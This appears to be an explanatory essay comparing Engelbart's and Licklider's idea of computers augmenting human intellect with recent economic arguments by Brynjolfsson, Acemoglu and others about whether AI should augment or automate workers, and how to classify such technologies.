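# Douglas Engelbart's augmentation ideal and the economic debate over augmenting or automating work

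## What did Engelbart and Licklider mean by augmenting people?

Augmentation means using technology to extend what people can do, while automation means using machines to do tasks that people did before. In the early 1960s two American computing researchers, Douglas Engelbart and J.C.R. Licklider, argued that computers should work with people and enlarge their abilities. Since 2022 Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists have made a similar case about artificial intelligence, based on its effects on workers. Whether the economists are defending the same idea depends on what Engelbart and Licklider meant.

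In economists' terms, an office spreadsheet can automate a task, substitute for one worker and complement another, all at the same time. It automates addition by totaling columns of figures that a clerk used to add by hand. It substitutes for the clerk if the firm can use it in the clerk's place. It complements the firm's accountant if it makes her labor more valuable, for example by letting her compare ten budgets in the time one used to take.

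### Engelbart's trained human

Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park, California, wrote his founding report for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines its title phrase as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it as far as he needs to, and to solve it. The gains could be faster understanding, better solutions, or solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. His examples of complex situations were the professional problems of diplomats, executives, scientists, attorneys and designers. He wanted a whole way of working that made room for hunches and trial and error alongside the electronics, rather than "isolated clever tricks".

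This definition concerns what the person can now understand and solve, and it sets no limit on how much of the work a machine may do.

Engelbart's unit of analysis was larger than the person, too. People rarely tackle complex problems with their native abilities alone, and he sorted the things that help them into four classes, which were artifacts (physical objects, from pencils to computers), language (the concepts and symbols in which someone thinks), methodology (the procedures and strategies that organize the work) and training in all of these. He called the whole the H-LAM/T system, for human, language, artifacts, methodology and training. Some people joked during the study that he was after an "intelligence amplifier". Engelbart first rejected the phrase, then accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence would belong to the system and nobody's native intelligence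 would rise.

He broke the activity of this system into processes, and those into smaller processes, somewhat as economists now break a job into tasks. In the version he published a year later, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he listed three kinds: those a person carries out unaided, those an artifact carries out without human intervention, and composites of the two. Someone can plan and compose a short memo mentally but needs a pen or a typewriter to get it onto paper, while a long memo requires paper at every stage, through successive drafts. Somebody must also decide which step comes next. Engelbart counted this supervision as a process too, and called the ability to do it the "executive capability".

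Engelbart expected the gains to come less from speeding up a single process than from what people would do differently once it was fast. He imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copies any printed line the user sweeps it across. A writer who could assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones in moments could put thoughts down in any order and sort them later, and could then manage more elaborate files and procedures than before. Engelbart also tested the opposite case by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, and hurrying made the letters bigger. He supposed that a civilization with only brick pencils would have kept different records and might well have thought different thoughts. The demonstration is slight evidence, but it explains why he would not consider tools apart from the habits that grow up around them.

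### The architect and his clerk

Engelbart illustrated his idea with an imaginary architect working at a screen about three feet on a side, with a small keyboard and a pointer. He called the computer the architect's "clerk". It already holds the survey data for a steep hillside site and shows the site in perspective, with the road above and the trees that will stay. The architect points to two spots and reads off the distance and the difference in height between them. He cuts an excavation into the hill, looks at it from overhead, and enters a six-inch slab floor and twelve-inch concrete walls. As the structure takes shape on the screen, he adjusts it, occasionally calling up handbook or catalog information.

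Then he turns to the interior. He checks whether glare from the windows will blind drivers, and the clerk computes that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Using a list of the people who will use the building and their daily movements, he follows each person through the day to see how the doors swing and where special lighting might help. The clerk combines these movements to find where people will get in each other's way and when the load on the utilities will peak. The finished design goes onto a tape, which another architect, a builder or the client can load, explore and annotate.

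By Engelbart's own categories, the machine does much of this work. The architect conceives the layouts, balances the building against its setting, and decides that glare is worth checking. The machine, which Engelbart named after an occupation, the clerk, draws, measures, looks things up, calculates and keeps the lists. Without it, people in an architect's office would have to do these tasks by hand or leave some of them undone. So the architect's capability grows because the system automates many of the smaller processes inside his work.

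Engelbart went further in a later part of the report, where a fictional expert user called Joe explains the system to a visitor. Joe compares the computer to a helper assigned to an inventor. The helper follows complicated rules very well but fails at any step that needs a larger view. The helper does routine processes alone. In harder ones, he does every step he can, stops when a step is too big for him, gives the inventor enough information to do it, and then resumes. Neither of them needs to understand the overall routine.

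This is augmentation in Engelbart's sense because the inventor picked the project and can now attempt more difficult ones. Out of context, the same description could be mistaken for one of a mostly automatic process in which a human handles the exceptions. Engelbart also used the word "automating" freely. He expected "significant gains from automating the H-LAM/T system", even if the computer only improved the planning and supervising, because people could then give more of their time and thought to the problem itself.

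### Why he preferred "augmenting"

A decade later, in 1973, Engelbart and his colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute explained why they called their research "augmentation" rather than "automation". They acknowledged that they meant to automate many human operations, and that "workshop automation" might therefore be a fair name. By "workshop" they meant the place where "knowledge workers" work, using the management writer Peter Drucker's term for people who create and apply knowledge. They kept "augmentation" because the new tools were only one part of what had to change. Conventions, methods, organizational roles, skills and training also mattered a great deal, and they thought "automation" would draw attention to the equipment alone.

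Seven years later, at a Stanford symposium on office automation, Engelbart gave a different reason for preferring to talk of augmenting. In *Evolving the Organization of the Future*, Engelbart (1980) valued extending "human-directed knowledge work" above "churning out our invoices with production-line efficiency". He asked his audience whether they pictured a more efficient ox cart or a more effective vehicle, such as a jeep, and allowed that the question might not be fair. The ox cart repeats his 1962 complaint about people who imagined a computer "just helping them do the things they do now". Automation, used this way, stands for a lack of ambition, because it means doing the old job faster when a different job has become possible.

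Engelbart's 1973 objection to the word was about scope, and his 1980 objection was about purpose. Neither was about machines taking people's jobs. He did worry about who would steer the technology. In *Toward High-Performance Knowledge Workers*, Engelbart (1982) separated the "Tool System" from the "Human System" of methods, skills, knowledge, language, training and organization, and noted that new technology adds directly only to the Tool System. He thought it would be "disastrous" if technologists and product planners drove the tools forward and left the human side to adapt afterward. He proposed deliberately investing in the human side, starting with specially trained and equipped teams whose performance would persuade the rest of the organization.

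### Licklider's partnership

Engelbart credited Licklider with the clearest general case for people working closely with modern computers. Licklider was a psychologist who had moved into computing. From 1962 he ran the research program at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency that led to commercial time-sharing, in which many users share one machine. Licklider (1960) took the title *Man-Computer Symbiosis* from biology. The fig tree depends on an insect for pollination, and the insect depends on the tree for food. He hoped people and computers would be coupled about as tightly.

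The computers of 1960 were a long way from that. A user had to think the problem through in advance, hand it to a programmer and wait. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and receive twenty feet of paper covered in numbers the following week, after the battle was over. Licklider wanted computers to help while people were still working out what the question was, and to work fast enough to be useful in urgent decisions.

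Licklider's evidence that computers would help people think came from a record of his own working time. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to note what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours instructing an assistant how to plot them, but once the graphs were finished he saw the relations immediately. To compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, he needed several hours to calculate comparable figures and a few seconds to read off the answer. He also found that he chose what to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. The record was informal and covered only himself, and he admitted that the sampling was inadequate. Still, if the 85 percent figure is roughly right, a machine that took over all the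 preparation would leave him time for six or seven times as much actual thinking.

Licklider's division of labor follows from the log. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask the questions, define the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations and fill in where the computer had no suitable routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the routine clerical work between decisions. It could also make elementary statistical evaluations of a proposed course of action, and attempt some diagnosis and pattern-matching in a "clearly secondary" role. Licklider expected the two contributions to blend so completely in many operations that it would be hard to separate them in analysis.

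Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. In the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from the engineer J.D. North, a human supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine only extends the arm or eye. Licklider wanted the machine to contribute something of its own. In the other arrangement, automation has replaced most of the people, and those who remain do whatever could not feasibly be automated. He called these systems "semi-automatic" and wrote that the humans in them "are there more to help than to be helped". Symbiosis also has people filling gaps for the machine, but it differs from a semi-automatic system in who sets the goals and judges the results.

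Licklider did not expect human-computer symbiosis to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of the functions then considered unique to it, and he preferred to avoid the argument by conceding the distant future to them. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". Before machines took over, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Engelbart set no such limit, and expected improvements to the human system to continue until every contributing discipline stopped advancing.

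### Wages and jobs

Neither man offered a theory of wages or employment. When they wrote about money, they considered whether the machine was worth its price to the buyer. Engelbart's fictional Joe reports that after fifteen hours of training, people from law, biology and other fields were certain that their new capability would justify the price of a work station. In a 1968 essay, reprinted in the Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990), Licklider and Robert Taylor, a later successor of his at the research agency, estimated that communicating through a computer cost about $16 an hour. They reasoned that this was worth paying if it doubled the effectiveness of a man who earned the same amount. They did not ask whether the man would then earn more, or whether his employer would need half as many workers like him.

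In the same essay, Licklider and Taylor came close to the economists' vocabulary when they wrote that the programs of the future would be "supplementary to one's own capabilities, rather than competitive". But this compares a program with its user's abilities, whereas a complement, to an economist, raises the value of someone's labor. They also described a software assistant, the OLIVER, that would take notes and handle minor matters for its owner. They expected readers to object that this was a secretary, and replied that secretaries would have OLIVERs too. The essay closes with a joke that unemployment would vanish forever because the whole population of the world would be busy debugging the network. Their serious social worry was whether being on line would be a privilege or a right.

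Both men assumed that the time a machine frees stays with the person who uses it. That is reasonable for a researcher in charge of his own work, but less obviously true of the assistant who plotted Licklider's graphs. Joe also claims that three augmented people working together are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without the system. If output scaled with numbers, they would do the work of thirty. Whether an employer would then keep three people or thirty depends on how much more of that work it wants. Engelbart comes closest to answering this on his first page, where he assumes that the complexity of human problems grows faster than population or output. If so, augmented professionals will never run out of problems, but they and the assistant would still need someone willing to pay them to work on those problems.

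## Why does Brynjolfsson want AI to augment workers?

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, bases his case for augmentation on who gains when a computer takes over part of someone's work, a question Engelbart and Licklider did not ask. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argued that AI that copies human abilities weakens workers, while AI that gives people new abilities lets them insist on a share of what it produces. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of machine intelligence, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's.

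Brynjolfsson says AI augments people when it enables them "to do things they never could before", and automates when it replicates abilities they already have. He adds that machines complement humans in the first case and become better substitutes for labor in the second. He therefore treats whether the task is new and whether the machine makes labor more valuable as a single distinction. The two often go together but don't have to, and parts of his argument depend on them going together.

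### How the trap closes

Brynjolfsson's argument begins with wages. If a machine can do what a worker does, her employer can replace her with it, so she can hardly charge more than the machine costs. More of the income then goes to the people who own and design the machines. Brynjolfsson thought this had already begun. Over the previous forty years, the average real wage of Americans with only a high school education had fallen while the number of billionaires had grown, and he considered changes in technology the biggest single cause.

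The worker also loses her say in decisions if the firm can own a copy of what she knows. Suppose a factory depends on a technician who can tell what is wrong with a pump from its sound. Nobody can buy that knowledge from her, and if she leaves, she takes it with her. Economists who study incomplete contracts (agreements that cannot cover every contingency) have shown that whoever controls an indispensable asset has bargaining power, and Brynjolfsson applies this to knowledge. No one person can hold all the knowledge needed to run even a medium-sized business, so firms have had to share income and decisions with many people. But if the factory records the technician's diagnoses and trains a model on them, it owns a copy of her knowledge. Once knowledge is digitized, a single owner can hold it, sell it, or combine it with everyone else's.

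Brynjolfsson then argues that economic power tends to bring political power. A fully automated economy could in principle support everyone generously, but people who were not needed for production could do little to resist if the owners later decided to give them less. He calls this the Turing Trap, an equilibrium in which those without power have no way to improve their position.

His evidence for the last step is the history of free trade. Economists had proposed to maximize trade and compensate the workers it hurt, but the winners reneged on the compensation as they gained power. This is a fair warning, but it is only one case. Retired people in many democracies live on public pensions even though they aren't needed for production, partly because they vote. Brynjolfsson has to assume that votes would count for much less once a few people held most of the wealth. That may be true, but the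 essay supports it mainly with a remark attributed to the judge Louis Brandeis, that a country can have democracy or concentrated wealth but not both.

In Brookings' *The Turing Trap* (2022), a webinar named after Brynjolfsson's essay, the economist Anton Korinek pointed out that economic models treat work as a burden and asked whether AI should free people from labor instead of augmenting it. Brynjolfsson answered that many people find work fulfilling, and that places where disability and welfare checks have replaced jobs have some of the highest rates of suicide and addiction. His main argument was that people whom the economy needs can bargain by striking or changing jobs, whereas people on a basic income depend on the kindness of whoever pays it. He expected people to remain indispensable for "a few decades", after which new institutions would have to protect their power.

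### Daedalus and the clay pots

Brynjolfsson also claims that augmentation creates more value in total. This is a separate claim, since a technology could enlarge the economy and still leave most people with less. He supports it with a thought experiment in which Daedalus, the legendary Greek craftsman, built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job his fellow Greeks were doing, from herding sheep and making pots to repairing carts and chanting over the sick. Labor productivity would have soared, and the Greeks could have lived at leisure. Yet their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours, because clay pots and horse-drawn carts have limited value, even when they are free and unlimited. Most of the value created since then has come from goods and services that no ancient king could have had. Brynjolfsson concludes that automating labor "ultimately unlocks less value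 than augmenting it to create something new".

The thought experiment, however, compares old products with new ones. It holds the list of products fixed when machines do the work and lets the list grow when people do. But whether a product is new is a separate question from whether a person or a machine makes it. A potter with a faster wheel still makes pots, while a search engine scans billions of pages without a worker, which no person ever did. If Daedalus's machines had also copied his talent for invention, they might have produced the new goods themselves. So the thought experiment shows that new products are worth more than cheaper old ones, and that a developer who only copies existing jobs is aiming low. To conclude that AI should augment workers, Brynjolfsson must also assume that people will be needed to invent or produce the new products.

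To support his case, Brynjolfsson notes that about 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is good evidence that new kinds of work have kept people employed, but it comes from a period when machines could do much less on their own.

His second thought experiment has the same gap. Brynjolfsson argues that Jeff Bezos would have cut costs only a little by putting robot cashiers into existing bookstores. Amazon instead rebuilt the bookstore around a vast selection, reviews and shopping from home at any hour, which was certainly worth more. But an online store doesn't need human cashiers either. By Brynjolfsson's own account, Amazon enlarged the abilities of its customers, who could now find and assess books in new ways.

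### Why automation gets too much effort

Brynjolfsson argues that firms do not already prefer augmentation, even if it is worth more, because markets reward automation more than they should. The standard theorem in favor of free markets does not apply when innovation changes what an economy can produce, or when a transaction harms people who are not part of it. Layoffs, for example, harm families and towns as well as the worker, and the employer bears little of that harm.

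He then explains why researchers, managers and investors favor automation. Researchers have spent decades refuting philosophers' lists of things computers would never do, and a professor who needs a project for a graduate student can always choose a human ability to copy. Because people already do the task, the professor knows it is possible and useful, which is uncertain for a task nobody has ever done. Managers can swap a machine into one step of an existing process and measure the result without redesigning anything. Labor is also the biggest item in almost every company's budget, and investors like businesses that can grow without hiring.

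Brynjolfsson thinks that automating a whole job is often harder, as well as less ambitious, than augmenting the worker, because a job includes many tasks that machines do badly. In a 2018 analysis of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. They assessed the machine learning of the time, so the finding is weaker evidence now.

Brynjolfsson argues that policymakers encourage automation through taxes. He imagines two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The first venture and its employees pay corporate, payroll and income taxes, while the second pays only corporate tax. This example does not quite show a bias toward automation, because profit is what remains after a firm has paid its wages. If payroll taxes are already among the costs, the owners of both ventures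 keep the same amount, and the government collects more from the first because it generates more income. Taxes favor automation when they take more of a firm's next dollar if it goes to a worker than if it goes to a machine. Brynjolfsson does cite research on this, which found much higher effective tax rates in the United States on labor than on plants and equipment.

He also compares the top federal tax rates, which in 2021 were 37 percent on labor income and 20 percent on long-term capital gains (the profit from selling an asset held for some time). Owners could defer the capital gains tax until they sold, and their heirs could escape it on gains made before the inheritance. The two top rates had been equal under the 1986 tax reform. Watson and Durante, in *2026 Tax Brackets*, list the same top rates for 2026 as for 2021, and a 2025 law made the income tax structure permanent. Erb (2026),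 in *IRS Announces 2027 Tax Brackets, Standard Deductions And More*, reports that the 37 percent rate will also apply in 2027.

But this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2026 a single person pays 37 percent only on taxable income above $640,600, and few of the workers a firm might replace earn that much. Watson and Durante also point out that capital gains tax often comes on top of corporate income tax. The effective tax rates on labor and equipment are the better basis for his complaint because they bear more directly on a firm's choice between the two.

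### His remedies

Brynjolfsson wants to remove the excess incentive to automate without slowing technology down, and he is glad to see machines take over dangerous and dull work. Governments could tax labor and capital income equally, or favor wages, for instance by expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up the income of low-paid workers. At Brookings he added that a value-added tax would treat labor and capital more evenly than the present system does. He compares such measures to a carbon tax, which encourages cleaner energy without specifying which kind to build. Similarly, officials would not have to define in advance which technologies augment people. He doubts they could, because most technologies both augment and automate, and much depends on how firms use them.

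He also wants public money for training. For each dollar a company spends on machine learning, it may need to spend nine on improving what its people know and how they work. But a firm that trains a worker may lose her to a competitor, so firms train too little, and workers often cannot afford to pay for their own training. Taxing labor and capital at the same rate would not solve this problem.

The third remedy is aimed at researchers. Brynjolfsson had noticed how quickly they reach any target, and he wanted them to have targets other than imitation. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, proposed "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The test's designer specifies who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation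 game* expresses the score as a production function, Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget, L is minutes of human time and Y is performance. The function gives the AI's score alone when L is zero and the person's when K is zero.

An invented example shows why all of these scores are needed. Suppose a person scores 60 working alone. Model A scores 80 alone and 82 with her, while model B scores 70 alone and 90 with her. An ordinary benchmark ranks A first, but a test of the team ranks B first. Her score rises with both models, by 22 points with A and 30 with B. But an employer who already has the model will ask how much she adds to it, and her wage is affected by that amount, which is 2 points with A and 20 with B. A developer who reported only how much AI helps people could present A as a great success for augmentation, although almost nobody would pay a person to add 2 points.

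There is some evidence that AI models rank differently when judged on assisting with work rather than doing it. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had language models either complete seven realistic work tasks themselves or write guidance for a weaker AI model. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best assistant. On three, the weaker model did better with no help. Because the worker and the judges were all AI models, the experiment supports the distinction between doing and assisting but doesn't measure how AI assistance affects people.

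Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. Because tests with people are slow and expensive, they suggest saving them for systems close to deployment and using cheap solo tests and simulated users before that. They accept that simulated users probably underrepresent human fatigue, bias and variety. While Brynjolfsson's reason is that he wants human labor to stay relevant, they also expect team tests to encourage useful habits in AI systems, such as asking clarifying questions and admitting uncertainty.

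### Capability and the value of labor

*The Turing Trap* doesn't mention Engelbart or Licklider. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab places centaur evaluations in an "augmentation tradition" in computing, but it doesn't name anyone either. Brynjolfsson's argument resembles Engelbart's and Licklider's, but nothing in the essay shows that he took the idea from them.

Other economists do make the connection. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw on Engelbart, Licklider and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned in the late 1940s about what automatic machines would do to workers. Acemoglu and Johnson call their own ideal "machine usefulness". They want developers to ask how much a machine helps people, for example by making them more productive or creating new tasks for them, rather than how close it comes to human intelligence. Acemoglu, David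 Autor and Johnson quote Licklider again in their 2026 case for "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

Brynjolfsson's argument does resemble Engelbart's. He uses clay pots to make the complaint Engelbart made with an ox cart, that people use a new machine to do the old job faster. His nine dollars for people and organization recall Engelbart's plea to invest in the human side of the system. Like Licklider, who expected symbiosis to last for an interim of uncertain length, Brynjolfsson defends an arrangement that he expects to end.

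However, Engelbart wanted people to be able to solve harder problems, while the economists want people's labor to be worth more. Either can happen without the other. If software let every architect design ten buildings in the time one used to take, but clients wanted only twice as many buildings, architects would be more capable and most of them would be out of work. A law requiring a human signature on every automated decision would create jobs for signers without making anyone better at solving problems.

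The two aims can even conflict. Engelbart's imaginary architect left his finished design on a tape for others to use. Engelbart hoped to make whole groups more capable partly by sharing knowledge this way. By Brynjolfsson's reasoning, this sharing also turns what the architect knows into something an employer can own.

### Why firms did not buy the violin

Engelbart's tools rewarded long training, and few firms took up his vision. The computer scientist Alan Kay said this was because Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and most people do not want to learn the violin. In 2013 Ashwin Parameswaran, who had worked in derivatives trading at investment banks, argued in Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* that this explains the reluctance of consumers but not of professionals, who have good reason to master a difficult instrument. He argued instead that employers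 pay for the performance of the whole system and value the operator's skill only as far as it contributes. It is often cheaper to make the machine smarter and hire someone less skilled, who is also easier to replace. He had seen banks transfer their traders' knowledge of how to price derivatives into software.

Engelbart also judged the system as a whole, so the disagreement is about whether training the people in it is worth the money. Parameswaran saw a risk in neglecting that training, because someone who watches a machine do nearly everything never acquires the skill to take over when it fails. A firm may still accept that risk if failures are rare or if others bear much of the damage.

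Brynjolfsson's argument allows the reply that the firm's calculation may be correct at the prices it faces, but that those prices are wrong from society's point of view. They include a tax advantage for machines and leave out much of the harm that follows a layoff. And when a firm saves money because its workers have become easier to replace, part of the saving is income the workers no longer have the power to claim, rather than a gain from producing more.

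This argument defends employing people, which is less than Engelbart wanted. At Brookings, Brynjolfsson's example of profitable augmentation was Cresta, a company whose software advises call-center operators while they talk to customers. He reported that operators using the software did better than either operators or the machine alone, and that the least experienced operators gained the most. A firm of the kind Parameswaran described would gladly buy the software because it gets better results from novices. Lower taxes on wages would help keep those novices employed but would not give the firm a reason to turn them into experts. Of Brynjolfsson's remedies, the training subsidy comes closest to paying for novices to become experts.

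## Can a technology be classed as augmenting or automating?

Brynjolfsson left the choice of technology to firms partly because he doubted that officials could tell tools that help workers from tools that replace them. In a footnote to *The Turing Trap*, he concedes that complements and substitutes are hard to distinguish in practice. Economists usually begin classifying technologies with the task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each done by a worker or a machine. A labor-augmenting technology makes workers more productive at tasks they still do themselves. An electric cable stripper augments an electrician, while a robot that lays the cable by itself automates part of her job.

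This sense of augmentation is narrower and easier to apply than Brynjolfsson's, which requires a new ability. But we can know who does a task without knowing who gains when a machine takes it over.

### The taxi driver's map

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, accept the distinction for the sake of argument but deny that it predicts how workers will fare. They write that "one worker's automation is another's augmentation", and one of their cases is the London taxi. Since 1865 drivers have had to pass a test of the city's road network called the Knowledge, and most studied for three or four years to do it. Digital maps automated the skill that distinguished these drivers by letting anyone with a phone find the best route, and the drivers' wages fell. Combined with dispatch by phone, the same maps let almost anyone with a car sell rides.

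In their model, a firm needs two tasks done to produce anything, navigating and driving. Everyone can drive, but only a few people navigate well enough to be worth hiring, so at first firms employ only those few and have them do both. Then software takes over the navigating. The software costs money, and firms lose some output because no one person does both tasks any more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one worker in three can navigate. She earns 1 a day, and the other two earn 0.6 each in other work, for a total of 2.2. With the software, each of the three spends the whole day driving and produces 1.2, of which 0.3 pays for the software. If the workers keep the rest, each earns 0.9. The navigator's income has fallen by a tenth, the other two workers' incomes have risen by half, and the total has risen to 2.7. But if every worker had been a navigator, adopting the software would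 have reduced everyone's income from 1 to 0.9. Agrawal and colleagues identify this case with the Turing Trap. Firms might be able to lower pay without installing the software, because the threat of it would help them in bargaining.

This good outcome depends on three conditions. Customers must buy 3.6 times as much as before without the price falling, workers must be scarce enough to keep the revenue left after the software is paid for, and people must go on doing the second task, which driverless taxis now threaten. Agrawal and colleagues have some reason to think AI will often automate the scarcer skill. They cite a 2019 study by Michael Webb, which found that the most common verbs in machine-learning patents, such as "predict" and "classify", are also common in the tasks of relatively well-paid workers.

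In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) consider the same change in the United States, where they count about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018. (Their main text calls this a rise of around 60 percent, but it is 170 percent.) Over the same period, these drivers' average income fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker because it turned the drivers' knowledge into a cheap commodity, although they acknowledge that the newcomers far outnumber the drivers who lost. The two groups of economists agree about who won and who lost, but disagree about whose losses should determine how to classify the technology.

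### A power wrench and a robot

The price of the product, which the taxi model holds fixed, can matter more than the kind of tool. Suppose 100 people repair a town's bicycles. A power wrench lets each mechanic finish twice as many repairs an hour. A robot instead does the part of each repair that used to take half the mechanic's time, at negligible cost. In the task model the wrench is labor-augmenting and the robot is automation, but either one halves the human time a repair takes.

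If labor is the only cost and the price follows cost, the price of a repair also halves. The effect on employment then depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With a constant elasticity, halving the price multiplies the number of repairs by 2^*e*. Each repair needs half the labor with either the wrench or the robot, so in both cases the demand for labor changes by a factor of 2^*e* / 2, or 2^(*e*−1). At an elasticity of 0.5 the factor is about 0.71, and the town needs 71 mechanics. At 1.5 it is about 1.41, and the town needs 141.

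The example leaves out the other costs of a repair. If labor is only half the cost, either tool lowers the price by a quarter rather than a half, and the town needs only 77 mechanics even at an elasticity of 1.5. The example also leaves out the robot's owner, who charges for its use, so part of each payment that used to go to mechanics now goes to the owner. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues maintain that automation lowers labor's share of income in an industry even when it raises wages.

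The example also doesn't show which skills keep their value. If the robot diagnoses problems and leaves people to lift bicycles onto the stand, the town could employ 141 people and pay them much less than it paid the original 100. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Both technologies save labor. The word processor took over typing and editing chores, but AI threatens to devalue the ability to craft a story, which is what studios pay writers for. So classing a technology as augmenting or automating does little to predict the number of jobs, but asking which tasks it takes over helps predict who will be paid well.

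### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories and ask whether each is pro-worker, meaning it makes expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

| Category | What it does | Their example | Is it pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better at tasks they already do | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Ambiguous |
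| Automation | Gives workers' tasks to machines | Cable-installing robot | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fiber-optic cabling | Yes |

The two kinds of augmenting technology can help or hurt workers because, as in the bicycle example, prices may fall faster than output rises. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only new task-creating technology unambiguously pro-worker, and even then the work must require expertise that few people have. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but people could learn them quickly and the pay was low. Acemoglu and colleagues count these jobs as more work rather than new work.

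Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the categories with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so airlines would have no reason to pay for a mechanic's training. The AMT (aviation maintenance technician) Assistant works with trained mechanics. It studies their photographs and notes, recommends tests, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. Mechanics can take on new work by repairing rare faults they couldn't fix before, but novices can also do jobs that airlines used to reserve for veterans. Because of this leveling, Acemoglu and colleagues call the Assistant only "much closer" to pro-worker AI. They consider the third tool, AMT Liftoff, unequivocally pro-worker because it trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, a job that almost nobody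 does yet.

But the new tasks in the Liftoff example come from the rockets. If the space industry shrank, the training would be worth little. If thousands of people already serviced spacecraft, the same program would help novices compete with them and would count as an expertise-leveling technology. Acemoglu and colleagues partly concede this when they imagine today's trainees complaining about a "Liftoff II" that speeds up the next entrants. The program's category depends on who is already employed and how fast the industry is growing, which its designer doesn't control.

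The real tools they describe are no easier to classify. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers has reportedly halved the time it takes to write a maintenance report. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for these workers, but they have no wage data, and the effect on employment depends on how many more reports customers want. Another assistant, Empowerment Companion, gives custodians instructions and checks the result by computer vision. Amazon's Flex app also directs and monitors its drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues call Companion, but not Flex, potentially pro-worker, though they guess that the two use much the same technology and attribute the difference to "intention".

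Their best-documented case is a chatbot that lets hearing-impaired couriers in China communicate with customers by phone. It closed the gap in customer reviews between these couriers and others. The chatbot is plainly good for the people who use it, but other couriers were already phoning customers, so by the five categories it levels expertise instead of creating a task.

### Why the market might choose badly

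Acemoglu and colleagues believe that firms invest too little in pro-worker AI, although they admit that no authoritative estimates exist and that their evidence is anecdotal. They blame the incentives of both buyers and developers.

Workers whose knowledge is essential to a profitable product can often earn more than they would elsewhere, and economists call the excess a rent. Suppose a firm pays its technicians $60 million a year, their next-best jobs would pay $40 million, and machines could do the same work for $50 million. By automating, the firm saves $10 million and the technicians lose $20 million. The machines cost $50 million but free labor worth only $40 million elsewhere, so the economy is $10 million worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn high rents. Managers fighting a union may also automate to depend less on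 its members.

Developers build what these buyers want. The leading AI companies already specialize in selling automation software to businesses, and many start-ups build on their platforms or hope to sell to them, so an early focus on automation tends to persist. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology. They think computer scientists have made it their field's highest goal to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities.

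They propose nine policies. The economist Karthik Tadepalli divides these into policies that would change AI itself and policies that would change the incentives to automate. Tadepalli (2026), in *There’s no such thing as pro-worker AI*, puts three in the first group: buying pro-worker AI for health care and education, funding it with research grants, and offering prizes for it. Recruiting AI experts into government, which he leaves out, would mainly support these. In the second group are five policies:

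- taxing the hiring of workers no more heavily than equipment and software, as Brynjolfsson also wants
- enforcing antitrust law against dominant AI companies
- giving workers a say in how employers use AI
- protecting workers' expertise when firms train AI on it
- loosening the licensing rules that reserve tasks for certain occupations

### Scarcity, looms and fertilizer

The economist Joshua Gans, who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, objected that the definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. Expertise is well paid because it is scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues make this point themselves by comparing air traffic controllers, who typically earn about $145,000, with school crossing guards, who earn about $40,000 and can learn the job in one to three days. But a tool that expands workers' capabilities makes those capabilities less scarce. Gans points out that education does the same.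 People who could read did very well when few others could, and lost that advantage once schools taught everyone. Yet nobody concludes that universal schooling is bad for workers.

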